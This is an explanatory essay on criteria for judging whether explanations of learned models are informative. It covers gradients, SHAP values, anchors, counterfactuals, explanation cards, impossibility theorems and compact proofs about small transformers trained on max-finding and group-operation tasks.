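# How to judge whether an explanation of a learned model is informative

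## What it means for an explanation of a model to be informative

A learned model is a function whose parameters come from training rather than from a programmer. Examples include image classifiers, language models and reward functions that a computer infers from someone's behaviour. People write the training code, but it specifies little about the resulting model. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network holds its knowledge in millions of weights. Reading the code will not explain why the network classified a particular photograph as a cat.

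*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen et al., 2022) defines an explanation broadly, as the information that a user gets from the model. It helps to narrow this to the information a user gets about the model beyond its output. An explanation is then informative if it teaches the user something about the model that they had not already learned from the output or background knowledge. Most researchers would accept roughly this definition, but they disagree about how to measure informativeness and whether a single measure could work for every model.

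### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank uses a model to give each loan applicant a score between 0 and 1 based on their yearly income and debts, and lends to anyone who scores above 0.5. One applicant, with an income of 25,000 and debts of 20,000, scores 0.20 and gets no loan. What explanation could the bank give?

A gradient is the rate at which the score changes as each input changes slightly. For this applicant it might be +0.01 per extra thousand of income and −0.02 per extra thousand of debt.

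Feature importance scores divide a model's output among its inputs. SHAP, a popular method with roots in game theory, averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs can be fixed. Suppose the mean score over all applicants is 0.50. Fixing income at one applicant's value while debts vary across the population lowers the mean to 0.40. Fixing only debts lowers it to 0.35, and fixing both gives the applicant's own score of 0.20. Income therefore lowers the score by 0.10 if it is fixed first and by 0.15 if it is fixed second, which averages to a SHAP value of −0.125. The SHAP value for debts is −0.175, and together the two values account for the whole drop of 0.30.

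A counterfactual is another input, preferably one close to the original, for which the model produces a different decision. For example, the same applicant would have got the loan with debts of 4,000.

A rule marks out a region around the input where the model mostly decides the same way. One example is "income under 30,000 and debts over 15,000". If this rule has a precision of 0.95, the model turns down 95% of the people who fit it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines all these kinds of explanation exactly and follows earlier work in calling such rules anchors. All these kinds of explanation are local, because each concerns the model's output on one input.

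Other explanations describe what happens inside the network. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that researchers single out as responsible for some behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retells the standard small example, in which a language model reads the sequence A B C A B and has to continue it. Two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) work together. One copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. The other uses the second B to locate that position and makes the model more likely to predict C.

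Finally, an explanation can be text that describes in ordinary language what the model, or some part of it, is doing. The bank's letter might read "your debts are high for your income". An interpretability researcher might label a unit of an image network "borzoi detector".

### Faithful, understandable and persuasive explanations

A faithful explanation agrees with what the model computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two strengths of faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness also requires its intermediate steps to match the network's activations (the numbers its internal units take on for a given input) at each layer.

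An explanation can be faithful without being informative. "Your score depends on the income and debts you declared" is true of the bank's model, but the applicant knew it before applying. An explanation can also be informative without being faithful in the stronger sense. Suppose the bank hands out a two-line formula that agrees with its model on nine applicants in ten, although the model's internal computation is nothing like the formula. Subhash and colleagues count such stand-ins as explanations. With the formula, a reader can predict most of the bank's decisions, which they could not do before, so it seems wrong to call it uninformative. But a reader who wanted to know how the model reaches its decisions has learned almost nothing. Proposals for measuring informativeness disagree about whether such a formula is informative.

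Understandability depends on the reader's effort. Subhash and colleagues define an explanation's complexity as the cognitive effort needed to understand it, but find that the formulas in the literature mostly measure some kind of size. Short explanations are easy to understand, but they can easily contain little information.

A persuasive explanation can be uninformative about the model, and this is especially dangerous when the explanation is text. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the reasons that led the model to its decision from good reasons for solving the task, which may have nothing to do with the model. A fluent paragraph on why heavy debts lead to default will convince most readers whether or not the bank's model uses debts. Barez and colleagues think current research practice makes this worse by favoring persuasive explanations, since researchers often show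 that people find a method's results clear but less often check whether the results match the mechanism.

Being informative is a low bar for an explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) treats informativeness as a necessary condition on an explanation algorithm, and separately asks whether the people a prediction affects can use the explanation to answer practical questions. For example, a loan applicant might learn something true and new about the bank's model and still not know what to do about the loan.

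### Three limiting cases

Three degenerate explanations are useful for testing any proposed criterion, because each of them gets past some test that looks reasonable at first.

If an applicant asks a bank why the score was 0.20 and the bank replies that the score was 0.20, the explanation only repeats the output. Günther and colleagues use this example and call the explanation "perfectly faithful" but useless. It passes any test that only measures agreement with the model. It also passes a test in which readers guess the model's output from the explanation, at least if the test uses the same input that the explanation was about. To detect the repetition, a criterion has to compare what readers can do with the explanation to what the same readers could do with the output alone, and it has to test them on something other than that output.

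An explanation may not depend on the model at all. Günther and colleagues imagine a developer who always reports the largest coordinate of the input. The bank would then tell each applicant whether their income or their debts are larger, but not how much this matters. Every model the bank could have bought would have come with the same explanation, so the applicant learns nothing about the one it did buy. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some published methods for scoring input importance are also insensitive to the model's parameters. A criterion therefore has to test whether a different model would have led to a different explanation, which cannot be determined from one model and one plausible-looking picture.

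The last case is a full printout of the weights. It is new to the reader, every digit depends on the model, and it is completely faithful. It also rules out every function except the right one, so a criterion that only counts eliminated possibilities would rank it highest. Yet Lillicrap and Kording, who grant that the weights and elementary operations are a complete description, report that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to grasp how the processing works. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* raises the same concern about writing out the full chain of functions that a network applies to an input.

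The problem is presumably that readers can take in only so much, so a shorter explanation should help, but brevity isn't enough. Lillicrap and Kording argue that, so far at least, people have needed a compact description to understand anything. Their example is noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games but a three-rule strategy that never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short list of rules for Go. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and not obviously easier to understand. Penalizing length also doesn't rule out an explanation that repeats the output, since that is about as short as an explanation can get.

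One could fairly object that the printout is informative, because a program can run it on any input even though a person cannot read it. Whether it is informative depends on who or what counts as the reader, so a criterion has to specify the reader.

### Feature maps and sparse autoencoders

One way to narrow the problem is to ask only about quantities that people in the domain already care about. A feature map is a function, chosen by those people, that turns an input or a behaviour into a short list of such quantities. For example, a car's trajectory logged ten times a second for thirty seconds has 300 rows, each giving position, heading, speed and steering angle. A feature map might reduce these to two numbers, such as an average speed of 11 metres per second and an average distance from the kerb of 0.9 metres.

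Research on learning what drivers want relies on such maps. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) writes the reward for a trajectory ξ as θᵀΦ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) is the list of features summed over the trajectory and θ is a list of weights for how much each feature matters to the driver. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) includes closeness to the nearest lane centre and deviation from a set speed as features, and *Driving with Style* (2019) uses twelve features, including closeness to the kerb. Once the features are fixed, an explanation can be checked against their weights. If it leads a reader to believe that the reward falls as the car nears the kerb, somebody can check the weight on closeness to the kerb.

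Mapping a trajectory to a set of features discards everything else about it. A car that weaves gently and a car that holds its line can have the same average speed and the same average distance from the kerb, so anyone who judges explanations by these two numbers alone treats the weaving as unimportant. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) uses 46 hand-written features for a small simulated rescue task and lists dependence on the chosen features among the limitations of its evaluation.

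The term has an unrelated meaning in image networks, where a feature map is the grid of activations that results from sliding one small filter across a picture. Nobody chooses its meaning in advance; training does whatever it does. (To add to the confusion, *Driving with Style* has "feature maps" of yet another kind, spatial grids of the car's surroundings.)

When nobody has chosen features beforehand, researchers often look for them inside the network, usually with a sparse autoencoder. They use one because single units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the activations h at one place in the model, encodes them as a much longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero, and decodes z into an approximation D(z) of h. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises bad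 reconstruction, the second penalises activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each entry of z will stand for one thing, which a person or a language model can then name by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. But the training objective doesn't measure whether the entries are meaningful, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the resulting features may be illusory or play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

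### One measure or many

There is reason to doubt that a single measure can cover all of this, because an explanation that suits one user could fail another. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list without false positives, since acting on a listed item ought to change the decision. The scientist has time for a long list and can weed out false positives, but cares much more about what the list leaves out.

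Researchers have no common standard for judging explanations. In 2022, Subhash and colleagues complained that different papers called the same property "robustness", "stability" or sometimes "fidelity". In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues find a similar problem in mechanistic interpretability, which studies networks' internal workings. Researchers there grade sparse autoencoders on reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits on how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering vectors (directions added to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour) on how much the behaviour changes. All three can be used to steer a model, but their grades can't be compared. Many papers also report hand-picked examples and omit even simple baselines such as random activations, which makes it hard to tell whether a method found anything. Barez and colleagues propose a shared framework but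 leave open whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

Researchers disagree about whether there is one measure of informativeness for all models or only measures made for particular cases. They have given five main answers to what a measure of informativeness should track.

- An explanation is informative if it rules out models that the reader had thought possible, which is the idea that Günther and colleagues make precise.
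- An explanation is informative if it makes the model's behaviour less surprising, by an amount that one can count in bits.
- An explanation is informative if it helps a person, or a model standing in for a person, to predict what the model will do on new inputs.
- An explanation is informative if it matches the causes inside the network, so that interventions there have the effects one would expect from the explanation.
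- An explanation is informative if it agrees with features or rules that experts have chosen for the case, such as the position on a chess board or the criteria a surgeon uses.

Only the answer that relies on experts' features is explicitly domain-specific. The others still require someone to decide which models the reader thought possible, what would have counted as surprising, who makes the predictions and on which inputs, or how to translate activations into the terms of the explanation. If that decision takes as much domain knowledge as writing a feature map, these measures are less general than they appear.

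## Informative as ruling out models the reader thought possible

Günther and colleagues start from what the reader knows about the model before seeing any explanation. They represent this knowledge as a set of functions F, the background class, and assume that the model f is one of them. F might contain every decision tree with at most three levels, every function that a random forest can learn, or every differentiable function that passes through the training data. (A decision tree sorts inputs with yes-or-no questions such as "are debts over 15,000?" and gives the same score to all inputs with the same answers. A random forest averages many trees.)

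Take the loan applicant with an income of 25,000 and debts of 20,000, and write x₀ for these two numbers. When the bank reports a score of 0.20, the applicant can discard every function in F that would have given x₀ some other score. This leaves

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}.

The bank then runs an explanation method E and reports the result, E(f, x₀). Now the applicant can also discard every function for which the same method would have produced a different explanation. This leaves

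F_explain = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}.

An input can have several valid counterfactuals or anchors, so for these kinds of explanation, F_explain contains the functions for which the reported one would also be valid.

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function, making F_explain strictly smaller than F_predict. This is very easy to achieve. Suppose F contains all trees of depth three and the bank reports the gradient. A tree's score is constant between splits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the applicant learns that it is zero at x₀. That rules out trees that split at an income of exactly 25,000, because they have no gradient there, but not a tree that splits at 24,999.99. The applicant learns practically nothing new about the bank's tree, even though the explanation is non-trivial.

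Günther and colleagues therefore ask for something stronger, which is that the explanation should narrow down what the model does on other inputs. Draw a sample S of n inputs at random from the population. Each function g in F_predict assigns a list of scores (g(x₁), …, g(xₙ)) to the sample. Write F_predict|S for the set of all lists that these functions can produce, and F_explain|S for the corresponding set after the explanation. The explanation is informative for n if

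Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0.

The explanation must have a nonzero probability of ruling out a combination of scores for n random people that was still possible given the prediction alone. A method is informative on F if this holds for every f in F, almost every x₀ and every large enough n. It is fully uninformative on F if this probability is zero for every f in F, almost every x₀ and every n.

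This definition correctly counts explanations as uninformative when a bank just repeats the score or a developer gives explanations that don't depend on the model, because in both cases F_explain equals F_predict. But it also counts the full printout of the weights as informative, because it doesn't consider how much the reader can take in.

The result also depends on F, which is a general problem for such criteria. An explanation can make no difference if F is too large or too small. F is too small, for example, if the reader already knew that every function in it has the gradient (1, 1, …, 1), since reporting the gradient then rules out none of them.

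### Gradients on straight and wiggly functions

Suppose the applicant knows that the bank's score is an affine function, which means a weighted sum of income and debts plus a constant. The bank reports the score of 0.20 and the same gradient as before, and only one affine function fits:

score = 0.20 + 0.01 × (income − 25) − 0.02 × (debts − 20), with both amounts in thousands.

The applicant can now work out anyone's score. For example, someone with the same debts and an income of 40,000 gets 0.35. F_explain contains a single function, so the gradient was about as informative as an explanation can be.

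A slightly larger F could contain every differentiable function that stays within 0.001 of some affine function. One such function falls by 0.04 per thousand of income, plus a small ripple of 0.001 × sin(50 × (income − 25)). At an income of 25,000, the ripple adds nothing to the score but adds 0.05 to the slope. The gradient there is still +0.01, although the score falls steeply as income rises. An applicant who sees a slope of +0.01 therefore can't tell whether a higher income would help or hurt. A ripple a thousand times smaller would cause the same problem if it oscillated a thousand times faster, because its slope would be the same.

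We can prove that the gradient is fully uninformative here. Let g be any function in F_predict, and let n people be drawn at random. With probability 1 none of them has exactly the data x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them. We can then build a new function that equals f in the inner half of the ball, equals g outside the ball, and passes smoothly from one to the other in between. The new function has the gradient of f at x₀, so it belongs to F_explain, and it gives the n people the same scores as g. Since f and g are continuous and agree at x₀, they are almost equal inside a small enough ball, so the new function also stays within 0.001 of an affine one. Every combination of scores that was possible before the applicant saw the gradient is therefore still possible afterwards.

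The same construction works if F contains all differentiable functions. A cap on steepness doesn't help, because a function can obey the cap and still change direction immediately after x₀. But if the reader also knows a cap on how fast the gradient changes, then a score that is rising at x₀ must keep rising for some distance, and the gradient becomes informative.

### SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals

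Günther and colleagues prove similar results for the other common kinds of local explanation. A weak counterfactual here is any input that gets the opposite decision, and a strong counterfactual is the nearest such input.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative on | Informative on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with capped steepness; polynomials of any degree | Affine functions; functions with capped steepness and capped change of gradient; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
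| SHAP values | Trees of any depth; sums of one-input trees of any depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | — | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees up to a known depth; functions with capped steepness, if the bank also reports the score at the counterfactual |
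| Strong counterfactual | — | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

The SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the function's average and on its values at inputs that share at least one coordinate with x₀. For the bank, these are people with an income of exactly 25,000 or debts of exactly 20,000. If both quantities vary continuously, a random sample almost surely contains nobody like that. So take any g in F_predict and build a tree that equals f on everyone who shares a coordinate with the applicant. Put a tiny box around each person in the sample and give them the score that g gave them. Finally, adjust the score in some unused region until the overall average matches that of f. The resulting tree has the SHAP values of f and the sample scores of g. (Real records are full of round numbers and yes-or-no entries, so people do share coordinates. Günther and colleagues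 assume a continuous distribution for simplicity and note that many of their results hold under weaker assumptions.)

SHAP values always add up to the score minus the average score, so an applicant with a score of 0.20 and SHAP values of −0.125 and −0.175 can infer that the average is 0.50. A tree of limited depth may need all its splits to fit a sample, leaving no unused region where its scores could be changed to produce that average. Some combinations of scores are then impossible, which makes SHAP informative. However, the proof uses only the average score, whereas the applicant probably wanted an account of their own case.

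A small background class isn't always enough either. Suppose a grid divides the inputs, income and debt, into cells, the function is constant on each cell with a known average of zero, and all real people fall in the cells on the diagonal. SHAP combines the applicant's income with other people's debts, and the applicant's debt with other people's incomes. Its values therefore depend only on the applicant's own cell, whose score the applicant already knows, and on off-diagonal cells that contain nobody, so they give the applicant no new information about how the function scores real people.

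Exceptions limit what an anchor can rule out. If the rule "income under 30,000 and debts over 15,000" has a precision of 0.95, the bank can still accept 5% of the people who fit it. Those 5% could include any finite group of people who fit the rule, because a deep enough tree can draw a tiny box around each of them. A precision of 1 leaves no room for such boxes, and anyone drawn at random from the people who fit the rule gets the same decision as the applicant.

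The distinction between weak and strong counterfactuals works in much the same way. The bank's affine model gives a score of 0.52 to somebody with an income of 25,000 and debts of 4,000, so this person is a valid weak counterfactual. If the applicant doesn't know that the model is affine, they learn only the decision for that one point. As far as they know, debts of 3,900 could still mean a refusal.

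The nearest point with a different decision lies just past an income of 31,000 and debts of 8,000, counting a thousand of income and a thousand of debt as equal distances. If the bank guarantees that no accepted point is nearer, the applicant learns that the bank refuses everyone within about 13,400 of the applicant's own point. This holds for the whole region, however complicated the function is.

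In practice, programs find counterfactuals by heuristic search, which doesn't guarantee the nearest one. Some programs find the smallest change to a single input. This doesn't help, because the search covers only lines through x₀, which a random sample almost surely misses. A weak counterfactual becomes informative if the applicant knows a cap on steepness and the bank reports the score along with the counterfactual. For example, with a cap of 0.04 per thousand, a score of 0.52 can't fall to the threshold of 0.5 within a distance of 500, so the bank accepts everybody within that distance.

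Günther and colleagues prove that where one gradient, SHAP explanation or weak counterfactual is fully uninformative, so is any finite number of them. The same holds for anchors with precision below 1 if their rules don't overlap. Collecting many explanations, as people do when they average SHAP values over a dataset, therefore doesn't help in these settings. Changing a function on an arbitrarily small part of the input space is enough to make it satisfy each explanation, so a rich class of functions can still produce any scores on the sample.

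### How strict the definition is

It seems odd that the anchor's 0.95 rule is uninformative, because someone could use it to win bets. Suppose they draw a person at random from those who fit the rule and bet that the bank refuses that person. The bet will win 95% of the time, whatever function the bank uses.

The definition fixes the sample first and then allows any function in F_explain, including one tailored to that sample. For any ten people, some function fits the rule and accepts all ten, so the rule excludes no outcome with certainty. But a bank chooses its model before the ten people apply, so ten acceptances would be extremely unlikely. By the same reasoning, the bank's two-line formula would count as uninformative on deep trees, even though it gets nine applicants in ten right.

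Günther and colleagues argue that an uninformative explanation lets the recipient draw no reliable conclusion about the model's behaviour beyond what they could conclude from the prediction alone. This is right if "reliable" means certain, but too strong if a conclusion that holds for 95% of people is good enough. When discussing the collection of many explanations, they mention the possibility of ruling out functions with high probability instead of certainty, but leave it to future work.

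The criterion was somewhat different in the paper's first version, which had the title *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). It used Rademacher complexity, a standard quantity in learning theory that measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. To compute it, draw n inputs, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the class that matches the labels best. The complexity is the average result:

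Rₙ(F) = E[ sup over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ].

Under the earlier definition, an explanation was informative if Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict). An explanation that fails the new test also fails this one, because the two classes can produce the same scores on almost every sample and so match random labels equally well. But an explanation can pass the new test and fail the earlier one, because the complexity depends only on the function that best matches each set of random labels, and removing other functions may not lower it. Günther and colleagues changed the definition because the new one is easier to interpret and makes their negative results stronger. Their positive results hold under both definitions, although under the earlier one the result for SHAP on shallow trees needs bounded scores to keep the complexity finite.

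Neither version measures how much a reader learns from an explanation. A SHAP explanation that reveals the average score and a gradient that reveals the entire function both count as informative. The definition also doesn't identify what the reader has learned or how they could extract it. Günther and colleagues see this as an advantage for negative results, because it means that no way of reading an uninformative explanation will help. They describe being informative as necessary but by no means sufficient for a good explanation, and they restrict the framework to tabular data, leaving text and language models for later. They accept that even an uninformative local explanation can be a useful heuristic for debugging code or exploring a dataset, where an occasional wrong inference does little harm.

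### Earlier impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues had already proved a related result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in a journal in 2024). They study feature importance scores, or attributions, and focus on methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and some reference value, such as the average output. It is linear if, roughly, its attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of its attributions for each function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

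Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. A user looks at the attributions to decide between two claims about the model, for example that the score rises with income near x₀ or that it falls. The test's sensitivity is the probability of concluding that the score rises when it does, and its specificity is the probability of concluding that it falls when it does. Somebody who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for moderately rich classes of models, no test based on a complete and linear method can guarantee a specificity above 1 − sensitivity, so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing. Neural networks easily satisfy the richness condition. They also derive similar limits for recourse, where a user wants to know how to change the outcome,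 and for detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

Both groups find that attributions fail on rich model classes. Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions can't reliably answer a question fixed in advance. Günther and colleagues instead ask whether an explanation rules out anything about the model's behaviour on a sample, and they also cover anchors and counterfactuals.

The difference is clearest for the plain gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it succeeds at a sufficiently local task, while Günther and colleagues prove that it is fully uninformative on the class of all differentiable functions. These results are compatible. The applicant can conclude from a positive slope that the score is rising at x₀, but if the model could be any differentiable function, they can't know whether the score keeps rising for the next thousand of income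 or only for the next penny.

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once a user has a definite question, running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs can work better than using a complicated attribution method. For example, an applicant who wants to know how a higher income would affect their score could ask the bank to score the application with a few higher incomes.

### Explanation cards

An obvious objection to these negative results is that real models aren't arbitrary members of a huge class. Somebody trained the bank's model on ordinary data with an ordinary algorithm, and no sensible bank would want a score with microscopic ripples in it. On this view, the applicant has no reason to worry about functions that nobody would use.

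*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, by much of the same group, replies that the applicant cannot assume that the bank has been sensible. F represents what the reader knows, so if the model is smooth but nobody has told the reader, the smoothness doesn't help them interpret the explanation.

Ordinary models can also behave worse than one might expect. The group trained a random forest of 20 trees on Californian census data to predict whether people have a high income. In their example, a person who works the number of hours a counterfactual recommends gets the favourable prediction, but loses it by working even more. In a second forest, trained to predict heart disease, the SHAP values for age had opposite signs for patients who were neighbours in the data and almost the same age. The group chose these single cases as illustrations, so we can't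 infer from them how often such things happen, but random forests are very common for tabular data.

If what's missing is a restriction on the model, the bank can supply one by disclosing a property of the whole function, such as the depth of its tree, or by vouching for the explanation in a region around the applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative on functions with capped steepness if it comes with a radius r and a number δ, where the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance within the radius. Suppose the bank promises a δ of 0.001 within a radius of 5,000. The slope for income, +0.01 at x₀, then can't fall below +0.005 in that region, so the applicant can be sure that earning up to 5,000 more would raise the score.

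Explanation cards combine such promises with instructions on how to read them. In the proposal's example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000, and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the counterfactual will still work when she is two years older and that a balance slightly above $14,000 won't hurt, but an ordinary counterfactual guarantees neither.

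A counterfactual is stable if the decision is favourable everywhere in some box around it, where a box is a range for each input. It is stable around the input if, in some box around the applicant, the bank refuses everyone and the same change would help everyone. The group proves that, for continuous functions, a counterfactual is informative if it has either kind of stability and uninformative if it has neither. A guarantee that more savings never hurt is not enough by itself to make a counterfactual informative, because it covers only a single line of points.

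For a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice on the resulting card for an applicant without savings is to open a savings account with 100 DM. The advice stays valid for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. According to the card, the same refusal and advice apply to similar applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings. All of this comes directly from the tree's splits. A neural network has no splits, so a bank that uses one would have to establish the box another way.

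SHAP values are locally stable if, within some region, each stays within a stated tolerance εⱼ of its value at x₀. Since the values add up to the score minus a constant, the score can then differ from f(x₀) by at most the sum of the tolerances. If the two tolerances for our applicant were 0.05 each, everyone in the region would score between 0.10 and 0.30, and the bank would refuse them all. The group proves that, for trees and continuous functions with scores between 0 and 1, such an explanation is informative if the tolerances add up to less than f(x₀) or less than 1 − f(x₀).

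Even stable SHAP values can mislead a reader about the effect of changing an input. In one of the heart disease examples, the SHAP value for age was higher for older patients in the neighbourhood, but the patient's predicted risk fell when the group raised only that patient's age. This can happen unless the model is additive, meaning a sum of functions of one input each, because changing age can also change the SHAP values of the other inputs. The card checks whether the model is roughly additive near the patient. It takes the 50 nearest patients, varies the age of each, and plots the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction around the SHAP values. If the band between them is wide, the doctor should not read the plot as showing the effect of age.

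The theorem needs tolerances that hold everywhere in the region, but this card's band comes from 50 patients and from lines through their data. If the background class is rich, a finite number of such observations can't rule out any model with certainty, and neither can a finite number of SHAP explanations. The band is good evidence for a doctor who thinks the model is unlikely to behave strangely between those patients, but that doctor is again relying on an assumption that nobody has guaranteed.

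The group suggests that cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, Article 13 will require providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation. The group leaves user studies to future work, so we don't yet know whether loan applicants and doctors would draw better conclusions with a card than without one. Someone also has to design a new card for each explanation method and each use, and decide which conclusions its readers are likely to draw.

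## Informative as making the model's behaviour less surprising

Günther and colleagues count only what an explanation rules out for certain, so a rule that holds for 95% of applicants counts as uninformative. Other researchers measure informativeness by degree, either by how much work an explanation saves someone checking the model's behaviour or by how much less surprising it makes that behaviour. Both measures treat a good explanation as a form of compression. For example, someone who knows that a network ignores the order of its inputs can test one ordering and skip the rest.

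### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure an explanation by the proof it makes possible. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

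Each network has a single attention head, which gives every number in the input a weight and blends information about the numbers in proportion to their weights. Gross and colleagues found that a number's weight barely depends on its position or on which number comes last, but grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one. The number 50 therefore gets about 140 times as much weight as 46. The head then copies what it attends to into the output scores, so the largest number usually gets the highest score. A direct path from the last number to the output contributes almost nothing.

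To turn this interpretation into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program that takes a network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. They prove that the bound holds for any network of this design, so a wrong interpretation can make the bound weak but not false. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The simplest program runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. This requires no understanding of the network, and the resulting bound is the true accuracy. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network answers correctly on simpler inputs such as 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20, whatever the order of the first three numbers, then it must also answer correctly on their mixture, 50, 12, 30, 20. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.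 This "cubic" proof takes about four million times fewer operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. The bound is a few points below the true accuracy because when the network fails on one simple input, the program can't count any mixture that depends on it as correct, even though the network may get many of those right.

A still shorter proof can't go through every combination of three numbers, so it needs the rest of the interpretation. Since small numbers get so little attention, the program can lump together all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about what they add to the output. It can also replace the full table of attention weights with its main pattern, which is growth with size, plus a limit on the error. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

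| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average | Free parameters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention and direct path simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with worst cases taken separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude error limit for the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |

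The last column is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. For brute force, it is 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs.

Shorter proofs give weaker bounds because a proof has to allow for the worst possible behaviour of any unexplained part of the network. The proof with a bound of 34.9% finds the worst case for two parts of the calculation separately, so it may assume that the largest number is 9 in one part and 41 in the other, which is impossible for a real input. With the crude error limit, the guarantee covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

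The table of attention weights is a product of several matrices, and replacing each matrix with its main pattern introduces a small error. In practice these errors hardly add up, but Gross and colleagues knew of no short argument for why. They had to assume the errors combined in the worst possible way, which gave a total orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and made the bound trivial. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

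Some evidence suggests that this measure tracks understanding. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer free parameters. Among proofs of the same length that relied on the main pattern of attention, those for networks that fitted the pattern more closely gave better bounds.

However, the cubic proof achieves nearly all of the reduction in length and hardly uses the account of how the network finds the largest number. The rest of the interpretation shortens the proof by another factor of 16, but lowers the accuracy it guarantees by 25 percentage points. That factor would grow with a larger range of numbers. Most readers would probably say that "it attends to the largest number and copies it" is the most informative thing to know about this network, but it counts for little by this measure. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

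### Networks that learned group operations

A compact proof can also help decide between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements. The network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

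Two groups had already given conflicting explanations of networks trained on this task. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron sorts the rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed. In the simplest case, the network's weights contain five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and rearranging the five objects rearranges the points in the same way. Each neuron belongs to a pair of points. For inputs x and y, the neurons for all 25 pairs together give each candidate answer z a score that depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which describes how z differs from the correct answer. If an ideal network of this kind is right about one pair of inputs,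 it must therefore be right about all 14,400.

The proof uses this symmetry. A program builds the ideal network from the explanation, runs it once, and records the margin by which the correct answer wins. It then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal network's. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must also give the correct answer.

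Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Their program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared to 2.20 seconds for brute force. The average guarantee was 50.4%, because the guarantee was zero for most of the other networks. A program based on cosets gave a guarantee of zero for all 100.

Both earlier groups' observations were true of every network that Wu and colleagues examined. But the coset explanation doesn't specify how the neurons' contributions combine, so the program had to use the worst case for everything the explanation left open. The explanation is faithful in what it covers, but not informative enough to predict that the network works.

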